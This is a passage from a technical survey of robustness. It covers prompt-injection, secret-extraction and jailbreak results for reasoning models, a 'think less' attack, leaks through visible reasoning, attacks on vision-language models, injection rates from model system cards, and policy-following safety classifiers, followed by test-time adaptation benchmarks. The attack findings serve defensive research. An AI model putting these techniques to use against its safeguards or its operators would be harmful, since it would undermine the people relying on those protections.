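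An attacker can also use an input that makes the model answer after very little reasoning, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "think less" attack. It worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. An operator can at least spot this attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases at the same level. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that attackers could cause this deliberately. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures, because a confusing attack could cause both. Still, an operator can't assume that raising the effort level makes every answer safer.

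### When the attacker can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families and related projects. They used budget forcing to vary the models' reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

The benefit reappeared when only final answers were judged. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret written in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts explicitly told the models to resist such attacks, which gave them a clear rule to reason about. More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, where the boundary is less clear. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget.

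The results reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the secret, the unsafe content or the result of the injected instruction. As the reasoning budget grew, the robustness of DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-14B against injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

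Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something that should stay hidden. If each token carries a risk of at least $p$, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one failure in $L$ tokens is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of disclosing a secret, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The real risk probably varies from token to token, since a model may be less likely to write a secret just after its reasoning concludes that the secret should be protected. Still, a longer visible chain can't undo a disclosure that the attacker has already read.

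How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In an injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's answer or action. Reasoning that considers a planted instruction and then rejects it does little harm, so the largest drop in their results is also the least worrying. But a secret or a set of dangerous instructions does harm as soon as it appears on the screen.

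Hiding the reasoning removes the direct leak but not every risk. Some models can call external tools while they reason, so a bad intermediate step can have consequences before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting open models write tool calls in their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning always avoided unsafe calls with 100 reasoning tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. They did not test a commercial model with real tools. They also cite a public competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

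### The RICH hypothesis

Images were another weak point for o1. Attacks that other researchers had prepared against Google's Bard succeeded against a vision version of the model about 46% of the time at low effort and 39% at the highest effort shown. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, October 2025) proposed an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when the components of the attacked data resemble the model's training data.

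The argument is that reasoning improves robustness by helping the model follow an instruction, such as "ignore text in the image". But the model must first perceive the image correctly. If a perturbation makes the vision encoder (the part that converts the image into vectors) represent a ball as a cube, further reasoning starts from a false description. Adversarial training exposes the model to perturbed images, which should let it combine that experience with its ability to follow instructions.

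McDonald and colleagues tested three related vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA had a vision encoder that was fine-tuned on perturbed images at $\epsilon = 2/255$. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training at $\epsilon = 8/255$ during both its vision encoder's initial training and its visual instruction tuning.

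These are not reasoning models, so the researchers added computation crudely, by repeating a correct description of the image in the prompt, along with an instruction to trust the text. They then used PGD to make each model give a wrong answer about an object's colour, shape or texture. The table shows the average number of PGD steps needed across 12 tests.

| Model | Limit | No sentence | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
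|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At the smaller limit, no attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded within 100 steps. The results fit the hypothesis, because the most robust model gained most and FARE-LLaVA gained more when the perturbations were closer to those in its training. But about two thirds of Delta2-LLaVA's gain came from including the sentence at all, and with so few tests, the further gain from repeating it could be due to chance. An attack that needs more steps also takes more compute, but it may still succeed.

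A second experiment used the Bard images and compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. The three smaller models chose among 30 possible labels, and the two larger ones among 1,000.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images: direct / with reasoning | Accuracy on attacked images: direct / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% / 82.0% | 38.0% / 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% / 71.0% | 56.0% / 65.5% |
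| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% / 72.5% | 62.0% / 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% / 67.5% | 13.0% / 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% / 68.5% | 27.0% / 27.5% |

McDonald and colleagues stress that only FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA improved by a statistically significant amount under attack, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. With only 200 images, LLaVA-v1.5's gain of 6.5 points and FARE-LLaVA's gain of 9.5 points differ by six images. Delta2-LLaVA was as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, so its gain mostly shows that reasoning helps when an attack has had no effect. The two large models show that size isn't enough, since both remained far less accurate under attack.

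The hypothesis also held for a model trained to reason at length. InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B gained little robustness from thousands of reasoning tokens until McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its vision encoder on perturbed images. On an attacked photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the original model wrote that there was no snout and answered wrongly, while the fine-tuned model mentioned the snout 28 times.

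Reasoning effort therefore doesn't always replace adversarial training, which can still bring its usual loss of accuracy on clean inputs. With reasoning, FARE-LLaVA is 11 points less accurate than LLaVA-v1.5 on clean images and 21 points more accurate on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, FARE-LLaVA is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about a third of the images.

### Injection tests in 2026 system cards

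Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The available comparisons are mostly between reasoning turned on and reasoning turned off, so they can't show how results change between moderate and high effort.

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers prompt injections against an agent that operates a web browser. According to VentureBeat, the injections succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with reasoning on and no additional safeguards, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% with reasoning on and zero with it off. This small difference runs against the trend in the o1 experiments. OpenAI similarly found that Claude models resisted jailbreaks better with reasoning disabled in one scenario.

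A model's setting can matter more than its reasoning. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of just 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

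Later models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows low failure rates for direct injections but higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools. Because training and safeguards also change from one model to the next, we can't tell from these results how much reasoning contributed.

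### Training a model to follow a policy it receives later

Reasoning effort changes how carefully a model applies its rules, but an operator may want to change the rules themselves. A game studio needs violent scenes that a school would forbid, and a publisher in a country that bans alcohol may want stories without bars. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to take such rules from a written policy in the system prompt, the part of the input that the operator controls.

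Their training method, CoSAlign, works as follows:

1. Sort the training requests into eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violation.
2. Pair each request with four policies that permit different categories, so that the same request is acceptable under some and not under others.
3. Generate several responses with GPT-4o and with a version of it that rarely refuses.
4. Give each response an error score, with a small penalty for each permitted risk it contains, a medium one for failing to answer and a large one for each forbidden risk.
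5. Train the model to imitate the better responses, then to prefer them to worse ones.

The eight categories give 256 combinations of permitted risks. With ten ways of wording each, there are 2,560 policies.

Suppose the three penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3, and a user asks for a violent scene. These are the error scores for two responses:

| Response | Policy permits violence | Policy forbids violence |
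|---|---|---|
| Writes the scene | 0.1 | 3 |
| Refuses | 1 | 1 |

Which response is better depends on the policy, so the model has to learn to use the policy, much as a network in once-for-all adversarial training learns to use $\lambda$.

But a higher $\lambda$ makes the network less likely to misclassify an adversarial input whose correct label hasn't changed, whereas a new policy changes which answer is correct. A stricter policy may forbid more requests without making the model better at resisting jailbreaks. An operator can also test an image classifier at every value of $\lambda$ that will be used in deployment, but can't test a language model on every possible written policy, because policies can combine conditions and exceptions in endless ways.

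### How well models follow unfamiliar policies

Zhang and colleagues kept three risk categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of training to test how a model would handle policies about them. They compared CoSAlign on Llama 3.1 8B with the same model given the policy and five example answers in its prompt. The table counts only helpful answers, split into those that followed the policy and those that broke it.

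| Method | Familiar policies: followed / broke | New policies: followed / broke |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 28.6% / 1.8% | 20.2% / 3.0% |
| CoSAlign | 52.0% / 5.2% | 42.8% / 8.0% |

CoSAlign made the model much more useful, but the model also broke the policy more often. About one in 11 helpful answers contained something forbidden under familiar policies, and about one in six did under new ones. Average performance on general tests fell by less than a point.

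Automatically generated policies mostly list permitted categories, so Zhang and colleagues also used five detailed policies written by specialists. One, for a game studio, allowed blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Human judges rated 77% of the CoSAlign model's 200 answers as helpful and compliant, and 8% as helpful but in breach of the policy. The model did worst on requests that the policy only partly allowed.

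Someone who can write the policy can also switch off protections. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that the model's provider review each policy from an authorised customer, and that ordinary users never get access to the setting. An operator needs the same precaution with $\lambda$, but it is harder to enforce in a language model because the policy and the user's message are both text in one input.

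### Policies for a separate classifier

A year later, OpenAI applied the idea to models that judge content instead of producing it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a policy and a piece of content and reason before deciding whether the content breaks the policy. An operator can change the policy and set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. An ordinary moderation classifier instead learns the policy from thousands of labelled examples, without being given its text, and needs retraining whenever the policy changes.

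The models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its decisions under a policy matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks, without retraining the tool.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from a test where a model receives several policies at once and must judge the content correctly under every one.

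| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% |

The scores look low partly because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. The extra training clearly helped, letting the 20-billion-parameter model match GPT-5. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and the company says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. A written policy is therefore most useful when a rule is new or changes often.

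The extra training also seems to have made the models easier to manipulate in some ways. In one chat test, a user tried to get the model to say a phrase that the operator had forbidden. The larger model withheld the phrase 90.9% of the time before the training and 78.9% after it, and the smaller model's rate fell from 66.1% to 43.9%. OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chat and did not run this test on content classification. But people who post harmful content have a reason to include text aimed at the classifier, so an operator should test whether such text can change the verdict.

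## Compute, memory and delay

Adjusting a deployed model can require extra training, storage, working memory, computation and time. Developers do the training once, before deployment, but stored parameters take up space for as long as the model is in service. Working memory holds the intermediate numbers that a network needs while it processes a batch, and the program can't run on a device with too little memory for the peak. The number of operations per input largely determines energy use. Delay is the time between an input's arrival and its answer, and it doesn't always increase with the number of operations. For example, five networks on five processors do five times the work of one but answer almost as quickly.

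### Why a small update needs a large memory

Tent changes less than 1% of a network's parameters, yet it can run out of memory on a device that runs the unadapted network easily. For the scale $\gamma_c$ of one channel, backpropagation computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma_c} = \sum_{i,p} g_{i,p}\,\hat h_{i,p}$$

Here $\hat h_{i,p}$ is the channel's normalised value at position $p$ of image $i$, and $g_{i,p}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The software can compute $g$ only after the forward pass has finished and backpropagation has reached this layer, so it must keep every $\hat h$ in memory until then. Ordinary inference discards each layer's values as soon as the next layers have used them.

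Tent adjusts the scales and offsets of a model's normalisation layers. In a ResNet-50 these take up 0.2 MB, but updating them requires keeping much more data in memory. The first normalisation layer has 64 channels of 112 × 112 positions, or 802,816 values per image. For a batch of 64 images at four bytes per value, that is 206 MB, kept to update 128 numbers. All 53 normalisation layers together produce 11.1 million values per image, or 2.8 GB for the batch.

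Smaller batches reduce this memory in proportion, but they make the means and variances noisier. In ordinary training, developers can split a batch into parts and add up the gradients, but with Tent each part would get its own noisy statistics.

### A worked comparison

The next table compares four ways of processing an image with a ResNet-50. It rests on these assumptions:

- A forward pass takes about 4.1 billion multiply-add operations per image, and the 25.6 million parameters fill 102 MB.
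- Sending gradients back through the network costs about as much as a forward pass. Computing gradients for the convolution weights costs about the same again, but Tent skips this because it freezes those weights.
- The software handles 64 images or copies at a time and deletes intermediate values once nothing needs them.
- The ensemble's networks run one after another.

| Method | Operations per image | Stored parameters | Peak activations |
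|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 4.1 billion (1×) | 102 MB | About 0.5 GB |
| Tent, one update per batch | 8.2 billion (2×) | 102 MB | At least 2.8 GB |
| Average over 32 altered copies | 131 billion (32×) | 102 MB | About 0.5 GB |
| Ensemble of five networks | 20.5 billion (5×) | 511 MB | About 0.5 GB |

Tent needs the fewest extra operations and the most working memory. If the operator also updates all the weights using the 32 copies, as MEMO does, the compute rises to about 97 forward passes, with three for each copy and one for the final prediction.

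Measured times come fairly close to these estimates. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed adaptation methods on an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics processor with batches of 64. The unadapted ResNet-50 took 38.7 milliseconds per batch and Tent took 97.1, or 2.5 times as long. SHOT-IM updates the whole feature extractor to make individual predictions more confident while keeping the predicted classes varied. It took 3.1 times as long as the unadapted network, compared with three times under the assumptions above.

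Processing the copies can take less time than their operation count suggests, because a graphics processor handles many of them in parallel. AGC, the defence for CLIP that uses 32 copies, took only 60% longer than CLIP alone.

The delay also depends on whether a method predicts before or after it updates the model. Tent predicts first, and Sreeram and colleagues found that its predictions were ready after 41.1 milliseconds, barely later than without adaptation. The update takes another 56 milliseconds, which delays the next batch only if that batch is already waiting. MEMO has to finish its update before it can predict.

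### When the stream does not wait

Most adaptation studies give the method a new batch only after it has finished the previous one. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead supplies batches as fast as the unadapted network can process them. A method that takes $k$ times as long as that network adapts to only one batch in $k$, and the most recently adapted version of the model labels the batches in between.

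The experiments tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with batches of 64 for most methods and a reset between corruptions. The table gives average error. DDA cleans each image with a diffusion model.

| Method | Time relative to a forward pass | Error if the stream waits | Error if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| New statistics only | 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
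| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

SAR falls from second place to fourth, and SHOT rises from fourth to second. MEMO and DDA lose almost all of their gains because they improve only the images they have time to process. CoTTA updates the model on about eight of the 781 batches for each corruption. Its error is almost the same as with new statistics alone, so its updates probably contribute very little.

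The reversal depends on the network and the speed of the stream. On a vision transformer, SAR kept its lead over Tent, with 54.5% error against Tent's 61.1%. On the ResNet-50, SAR stayed ahead of Tent when batches arrived at an eighth of the maximum rate or slower. At every speed, EATA had the lowest error of the five methods tested.

A slow method makes fewer updates when the data stream doesn't wait for it, which can even protect the model from collapse. When Alfarra and colleagues ran the corruptions one after another without resets, Tent's average error was 84.6% if the stream waited and 65.6% if it continued.

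The test is lenient in assuming that a second copy of the model can label the skipped batches while the first adapts. In a stricter version with only one model, skipped images got random labels. Error rose to 87.0% for Tent and 85.3% for EATA, both worse than no adaptation. Of the kinds of adaptation compared, only using new statistics still helped.

### Deadlines in milliseconds

Alfarra and colleagues defined a stream's speed relative to the model's, but a camera's frame rate doesn't depend on the model that processes its images. Their rule also rounds processing time up to a whole number of intervals between batches, so if a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds misses as many batches as one that takes 200. Sreeram and colleagues therefore set deadlines in milliseconds and let one batch wait in a buffer. At the fastest rate, re-estimating statistics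 took about one millisecond too long, so it processed 50% of batches without the buffer and 97% with it.

Their test uses a single model and counts every image in a skipped batch as wrong, so the score is the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on those batches. The table gives scores on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. ETA is EATA without its penalty on drift, and CMF pulls the adapted weights back towards the original ones after each update.

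| Method | Time per batch | No deadline | A batch every 39.9 ms | Every 79.8 ms | Every 159.6 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 23.9% | 48.9% |
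| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |

At the fastest rate, SAR processes about a fifth of the batches, so it would score below simply re-estimating statistics even if it classified every image in them correctly. ETA is the best of these methods at half the fastest rate, and CMF is slightly ahead at a quarter of the fastest rate.

A second test represents a person waiting for an answer. It multiplies accuracy by

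$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)}$$

where $d$ is the extra delay, $\lambda$ is the normal processing time of 39.9 milliseconds, and $T$ is the total wait at which an answer loses half its value. Tent adds about 57 milliseconds when the next batch is already waiting. With $T = 100$, its answers keep 51% of their value, and its score falls from 42.9% to 22.0%. With $T = 50$ they keep only 15%. The shape of this penalty is a modelling choice, and few people sorting photographs would notice a delay of 57 milliseconds, so the strictest setting says more about automated systems than about human patience.

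The third test limits the total extra computing time. Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions, but it came first in only 29 of the 240 combinations of corruption and time limit across all three tests. ETA came first in 103, although it did not come first on any corruption without a limit. Sreeram and colleagues used default settings and a single random seed, so small differences between methods are uncertain, but the processing times that cause the largest changes in rank are much more stable.

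### Small devices

A method's relative speed also depends on the processor. Sreeram and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10-C on the RTX 4080 and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Tent's update took about as long as a forward pass on the graphics processor but 2.7 times as long as one on the Pi. When batches arrived at half the maximum rate for each device, Tent scored 79.7% on the graphics processor and 47.4% on the Pi. Re-estimating the statistics alone scored 77.2% on both, so Tent did better only on the graphics processor.

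Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, argue that phones and cameras should adapt periodically. The device collects images, adapts the model when it has spare capacity, and keeps the model frozen until it can adapt again. Adaptation then doesn't have to keep pace with incoming images, but the device must collect enough of them. On CIFAR-10-C with severe noise, a ResNet-26 classified 26.9% of images correctly without adaptation. SHOT raised this to 37.1% after adapting to 128 images and to about 74% after 8,192. Tent gave no improvement with 512 images or fewer. These scores are lower than in most studies partly because the frozen model doesn't re-estimate its statistics on new images.

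Danilowski and colleagues measured resource use on a Raspberry Pi 4B and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small board with a graphics processor. On the Pi, peak memory was 1.08 times that of the unadapted model with SHOT and 1.05 times with T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier and needs no gradients. They attribute the high memory use of most methods to gradient computation, but SHOT's 8% increase is far smaller than the estimate for a ResNet-50 suggests, possibly because software libraries take up most of the measured memory whether or not the model adapts. The result is weak evidence that a larger network with larger images would fit in memory.

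### Adapting on fewer inputs

ETA took 97.7 milliseconds per batch and Tent took 97.1, even though ETA, like EATA, learns only from selected images. Sreeram and colleagues explain that PyTorch, the software they used, still computes gradients for the images the filter rejects. Alfarra and colleagues credit EATA's success under time pressure to fast selection, but on average it took the same three forward passes as Tent, so its advantage seems to come from better updates.

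A program could get the saving by running all the images forward without storing activations, then running only the selected ones again with gradients. If the filter keeps a share $s$ of the images, the total computation is equivalent to $1 + 2s$ forward passes, compared with two for Tent. This saves operations if $s$ is below one half, and memory if $s$ is below one. However, the second pass would compute its means and variances from fewer images.

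Skipping the update for whole batches is simpler. In Alfarra and colleagues' test, Tent updated on about one batch in three and kept 83% of its reduction in error. Part of that reduction comes from the new statistics, which Tent still computes for every batch. It kept about 62% of the further reduction due to its updates. The average work per batch fell from about three forward passes to 1.7.

An operator can also stop adapting the model partway through the stream. With eight seconds of extra computing per corruption, ETA adapted to about 140 of the 781 batches before freezing. It still averaged 46.9% over the whole stream, close to the 48.4% it reached by adapting throughout. With two seconds it averaged 1.7%, far below the unadapted network, because the software had discarded the stored means and variances and too few batches had passed to build reliable new ones. In a test on impulse noise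 with a one-second limit, keeping the original statistics raised ETA's score from 0.5% to 22.7%. An operator who plans to freeze an adapted model therefore has to check which statistics the model will use afterwards.

### Storing less, or using forward passes alone

The memory for backpropagation grows with the number of images, channels and layers whose activations the software keeps. MECTA, a 2023 method, reduces all three by using smaller batches with a normalisation layer designed for them, dropping some channels from the gradient calculation, and no longer storing activations for layers that seem not to need further adaptation. In the ResNet-50 example, using batches of 16 and storing half the channels would cut the 2.8 GB to about 0.36 GB.

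The choice of layers affects memory use because early layers have few channels but many positions. In a ResNet-50, the normalisation layers up to the end of the first group of blocks hold 47% of the activations but only 6% of the scales and offsets. Freezing those parameters would therefore save nearly half the memory, but it would leave the earliest features uncorrected, so the operator would have to measure the effect on accuracy.

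EcoTTA (2023) freezes the original network and attaches small trainable networks to it, which reduces the memory needed to store activations for backpropagation. A penalty limits forgetting by keeping the adapted outputs close to those of the frozen network. The added networks need some training on source data before deployment, so EcoTTA is less convenient than Tent for an operator who has only the finished model.

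FOA (forward-optimisation adaptation, 2024) avoids backpropagation altogether. It adds a few adjustable vectors to a vision transformer's input and searches for good values by trial:

1. Generate several candidate sets of vectors.
2. Run the batch through the frozen network once with each candidate.
3. Score each candidate by the entropy of the predictions and by how far the internal features differ from those of source images.
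4. Generate the next candidates near the best ones.

FOA needs little more working memory than ordinary inference, and it works on networks whose compressed, low-precision weights make gradients difficult to compute. But with 20 candidates per batch, it would need 20 forward passes, while Tent needs the equivalent of two or three. FOA therefore suits a device that is short of memory but can tolerate delay.

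NEO (2025) uses neither gradients nor repeated passes. It keeps a running average of the features entering the final layer and subtracts that average from each new image's features before classification. If fog adds 0.5 to a feature in every image, the average also rises by 0.5, and the subtraction cancels the shift. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests, NEO added 0.3 milliseconds to a vision transformer's 98.5 milliseconds per batch and raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 59.2%. Tent reached 60.0% without a time limit but took more than twice as long. The best gradient method reached 70.1% but took six times as long as the unadapted network. NEO won none of the comparisons without a time limit and 81 of the 225 with one. On the ResNet-50, it gained only four points, much less than re-estimating the batch statistics did, but a transformer has no batch statistics to re-estimate.

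### Costs of each family

The table compares inference under each method with one forward pass of the same classifier, where 1× means no overhead. The times for new statistics, NEO, Tent and SAR come from Sreeram and colleagues, and those for CoTTA, MEMO and DDA from Alfarra and colleagues. The last column covers only gradients computed at inference, since almost every method uses gradients in training.

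| Method | Training before deployment | Stored memory | Inference cost | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New normalisation statistics | None | Unchanged | 1.06× | No |
| NEO | None | One average per feature | About 1× | No |
| FOA | None, but needs source statistics | A few input vectors | One pass per candidate | No |
| Tent | None | Unchanged | 2.5× | Yes |
| SAR | None | Copy of the adjustable parameters | 5× | Yes |
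| CoTTA | None | Three sets of weights | 103× | Yes |
| MEMO | None | Copy of the weights, for resets | 54× | Yes |
| Test-time training | Joint training with a second task | One extra branch | Ten gradient steps per image | Yes |
| Prompt tuning (R-TPT) | None | Original prompt, for resets | 47× | Yes |
| Once-for-all adversarial training | One adversarial run | 1.47× | About 1.02× | No |
| FLOAT | One run, up to 1.43 times faster per pass through the data | About 1× | One addition per weight | No |
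| Transformer with two tokens | One adversarial run | 768 extra parameters | 1× | No |
| Ensemble of five networks | Five runs | 5× | 5× | No |
| MixedNUTS | None if both models exist | Two networks | As little as 24.79% more operations | No |
| Averaged weights | Short fine-tuning | One network, plus the ingredients if adjustable | 1× | No |
| Optimisation against attacks | None, or an extra network | Often an extra network | Up to 518× | Usually |
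| Diffusion clean-up (DDA) | A diffusion model | An extra network | 810× | Yes, to guide the clean-up |
| More reasoning in a language model | None beyond the reasoning model | Unchanged | Grows with the tokens generated | No |
| Written policy | Fine-tuning to follow policies | The policy's text | Grows with the policy's length | No |

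## Which kinds of shift each method covers

A method that needs few resources is still of little use if it doesn't suit the changes that occur after deployment. Every method assumes that something stays the same between training and use, such as the mix of classes or the link between confidence and accuracy, and each kind of shift breaks different assumptions.

### Six kinds of shift

Most adaptation methods suit corruption, such as fog or sensor noise, which damages an image without changing what it shows. Fog alters the features of all images in a batch in a similar way, so new normalisation statistics can undo much of the change. A good model's confident predictions also stay mostly right, and entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels depend on this.

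After a change of domain, the same classes look different, as when a model trained on photographs is given sketches. Updating the normalization statistics can correct overall colour and contrast, but it can't supply shapes that the model never learned. The model's confident predictions are also less reliable. Averaging the weights of several models helps if one of them, such as CLIP, has already learned from many styles.

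Class frequencies can change while the images in each class look the same as before. At a kennel, where most images show dogs, recomputing the normalization statistics removes the signal that identifies dogs, and entropy minimization pushes other predictions towards "dog". Frozen networks, including conditional networks and mixed classifiers, avoid both problems because their prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others.

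A misleading correlation is one that held in training but fails in use. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, the model may learn to rely on the background and confidently call a cow on a beach a camel. Entropy minimisation then reinforces the mistake. MEMO's altered copies all show the same beach, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. A mixed classifier also fails if both of its models learned the same correlation.

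If an image belongs to an unknown class, none of the model's labels is correct, as when a zebra appears and the only options are cow and camel. The model should reject the image, usually on the basis of low confidence, but entropy minimisation raises confidence on every image it uses. MixedNUTS discards the accurate model's confidence, which might have shown that the image was unfamiliar.

An attacker uses an adversarial perturbation to break an assumption that a method relies on, such as the assumption that confident predictions are correct. Adversarial training prepares a network only for perturbations similar in type and size to those used in training.

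### TTAB: ten algorithms in their best case

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested ten adaptation algorithms on corruptions, domain changes, changes in class frequencies and misleading correlations. Its benchmark, TTAB, does not cover unknown classes or attacks.

Researchers found that small choices in the set-up can decide whether test-time adaptation works. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7%, depending on the learning rate and the number of steps per batch. With five steps, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 cut accuracy from 73.7% to 33.7%. Even when the researchers used true labels to pick the best number of steps for each batch, accuracy rose for several batches and then fell quickly, because a model that fits one batch closely can be a poor starting point for the next.

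They therefore used two procedures. One resets the model after every batch and uses labels to choose the number of steps. The other keeps the model's changes from one batch to the next and uses labels to choose both the learning rate and the number of steps. Both estimate a method's best achievable performance, which an operator without labels may not reach. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, chose settings without the test labels and found that some newer methods did worse than older ones. The only selection strategies that worked consistently used either a few labelled test images or the original training data.

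The results of adaptation also depend on the base model. In TTAB, models that did better on corrupted images before adaptation also did better after it, and SHOT could make a poor model worse. Training on heavily altered images produced better base models, which gained less from adaptation but still finished with the highest accuracy. Operators should therefore compare final accuracies rather than gains, since a large gain may only reflect a weak base model.

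Adaptation also failed to fix a classifier trained on an unbalanced mix of classes. Tent lowered the error from 12.6% to 7.0% on corrupted test images with the same mix, but raised it from 76.1% to 80.1% when all classes were equally common.

The next table gives error rates from TTAB. The class-frequency test uses undamaged CIFAR-10 images in a stream where a few classes dominate at a time. Waterbirds contains water birds and land birds on backgrounds that usually match, and the score is the error rate on the combination of bird and background where the method does worst. All methods carry changes forward except MEMO, which resets.

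| Method | Corruption: CIFAR-10-C | Domain: PACS | Domain: OfficeHome | Class frequencies | Misleading correlation: Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.3% | 39.5% | 39.2% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| New statistics | 27.5% | 27.6% | 39.6% | 77.8% | 38.1% |
| Tent | 21.7% | 22.7% | 37.6% | 76.3% | 24.2% |
| SAR | 21.9% | 22.7% | 37.9% | 75.8% | 34.6% |
| SHOT | 21.0% | 17.8% | 35.5% | 39.1% | 27.0% |
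| Test-time training | 20.0% | 26.6% | 42.2% | 9.0% | 24.0% |
| T3A | 40.3% | 31.0% | 35.7% | 15.9% | 22.3% |
| MEMO | 38.1% | 39.4% | 37.6% | 0.1% | 34.3% |

No method helps in every column. The class-frequency result is the most alarming, because new statistics raised the error tenfold even though the images had not changed. Test-time training stayed close to the unadapted model in that case. When corrupted images arrived sorted by class, test-time training lowered the error from 44.3% to 29.7%, while Tent raised it to 79.6%.

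Mild natural shifts can cause losses too. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar photographs, Tent raised the error from 12.8% to 17.9%.

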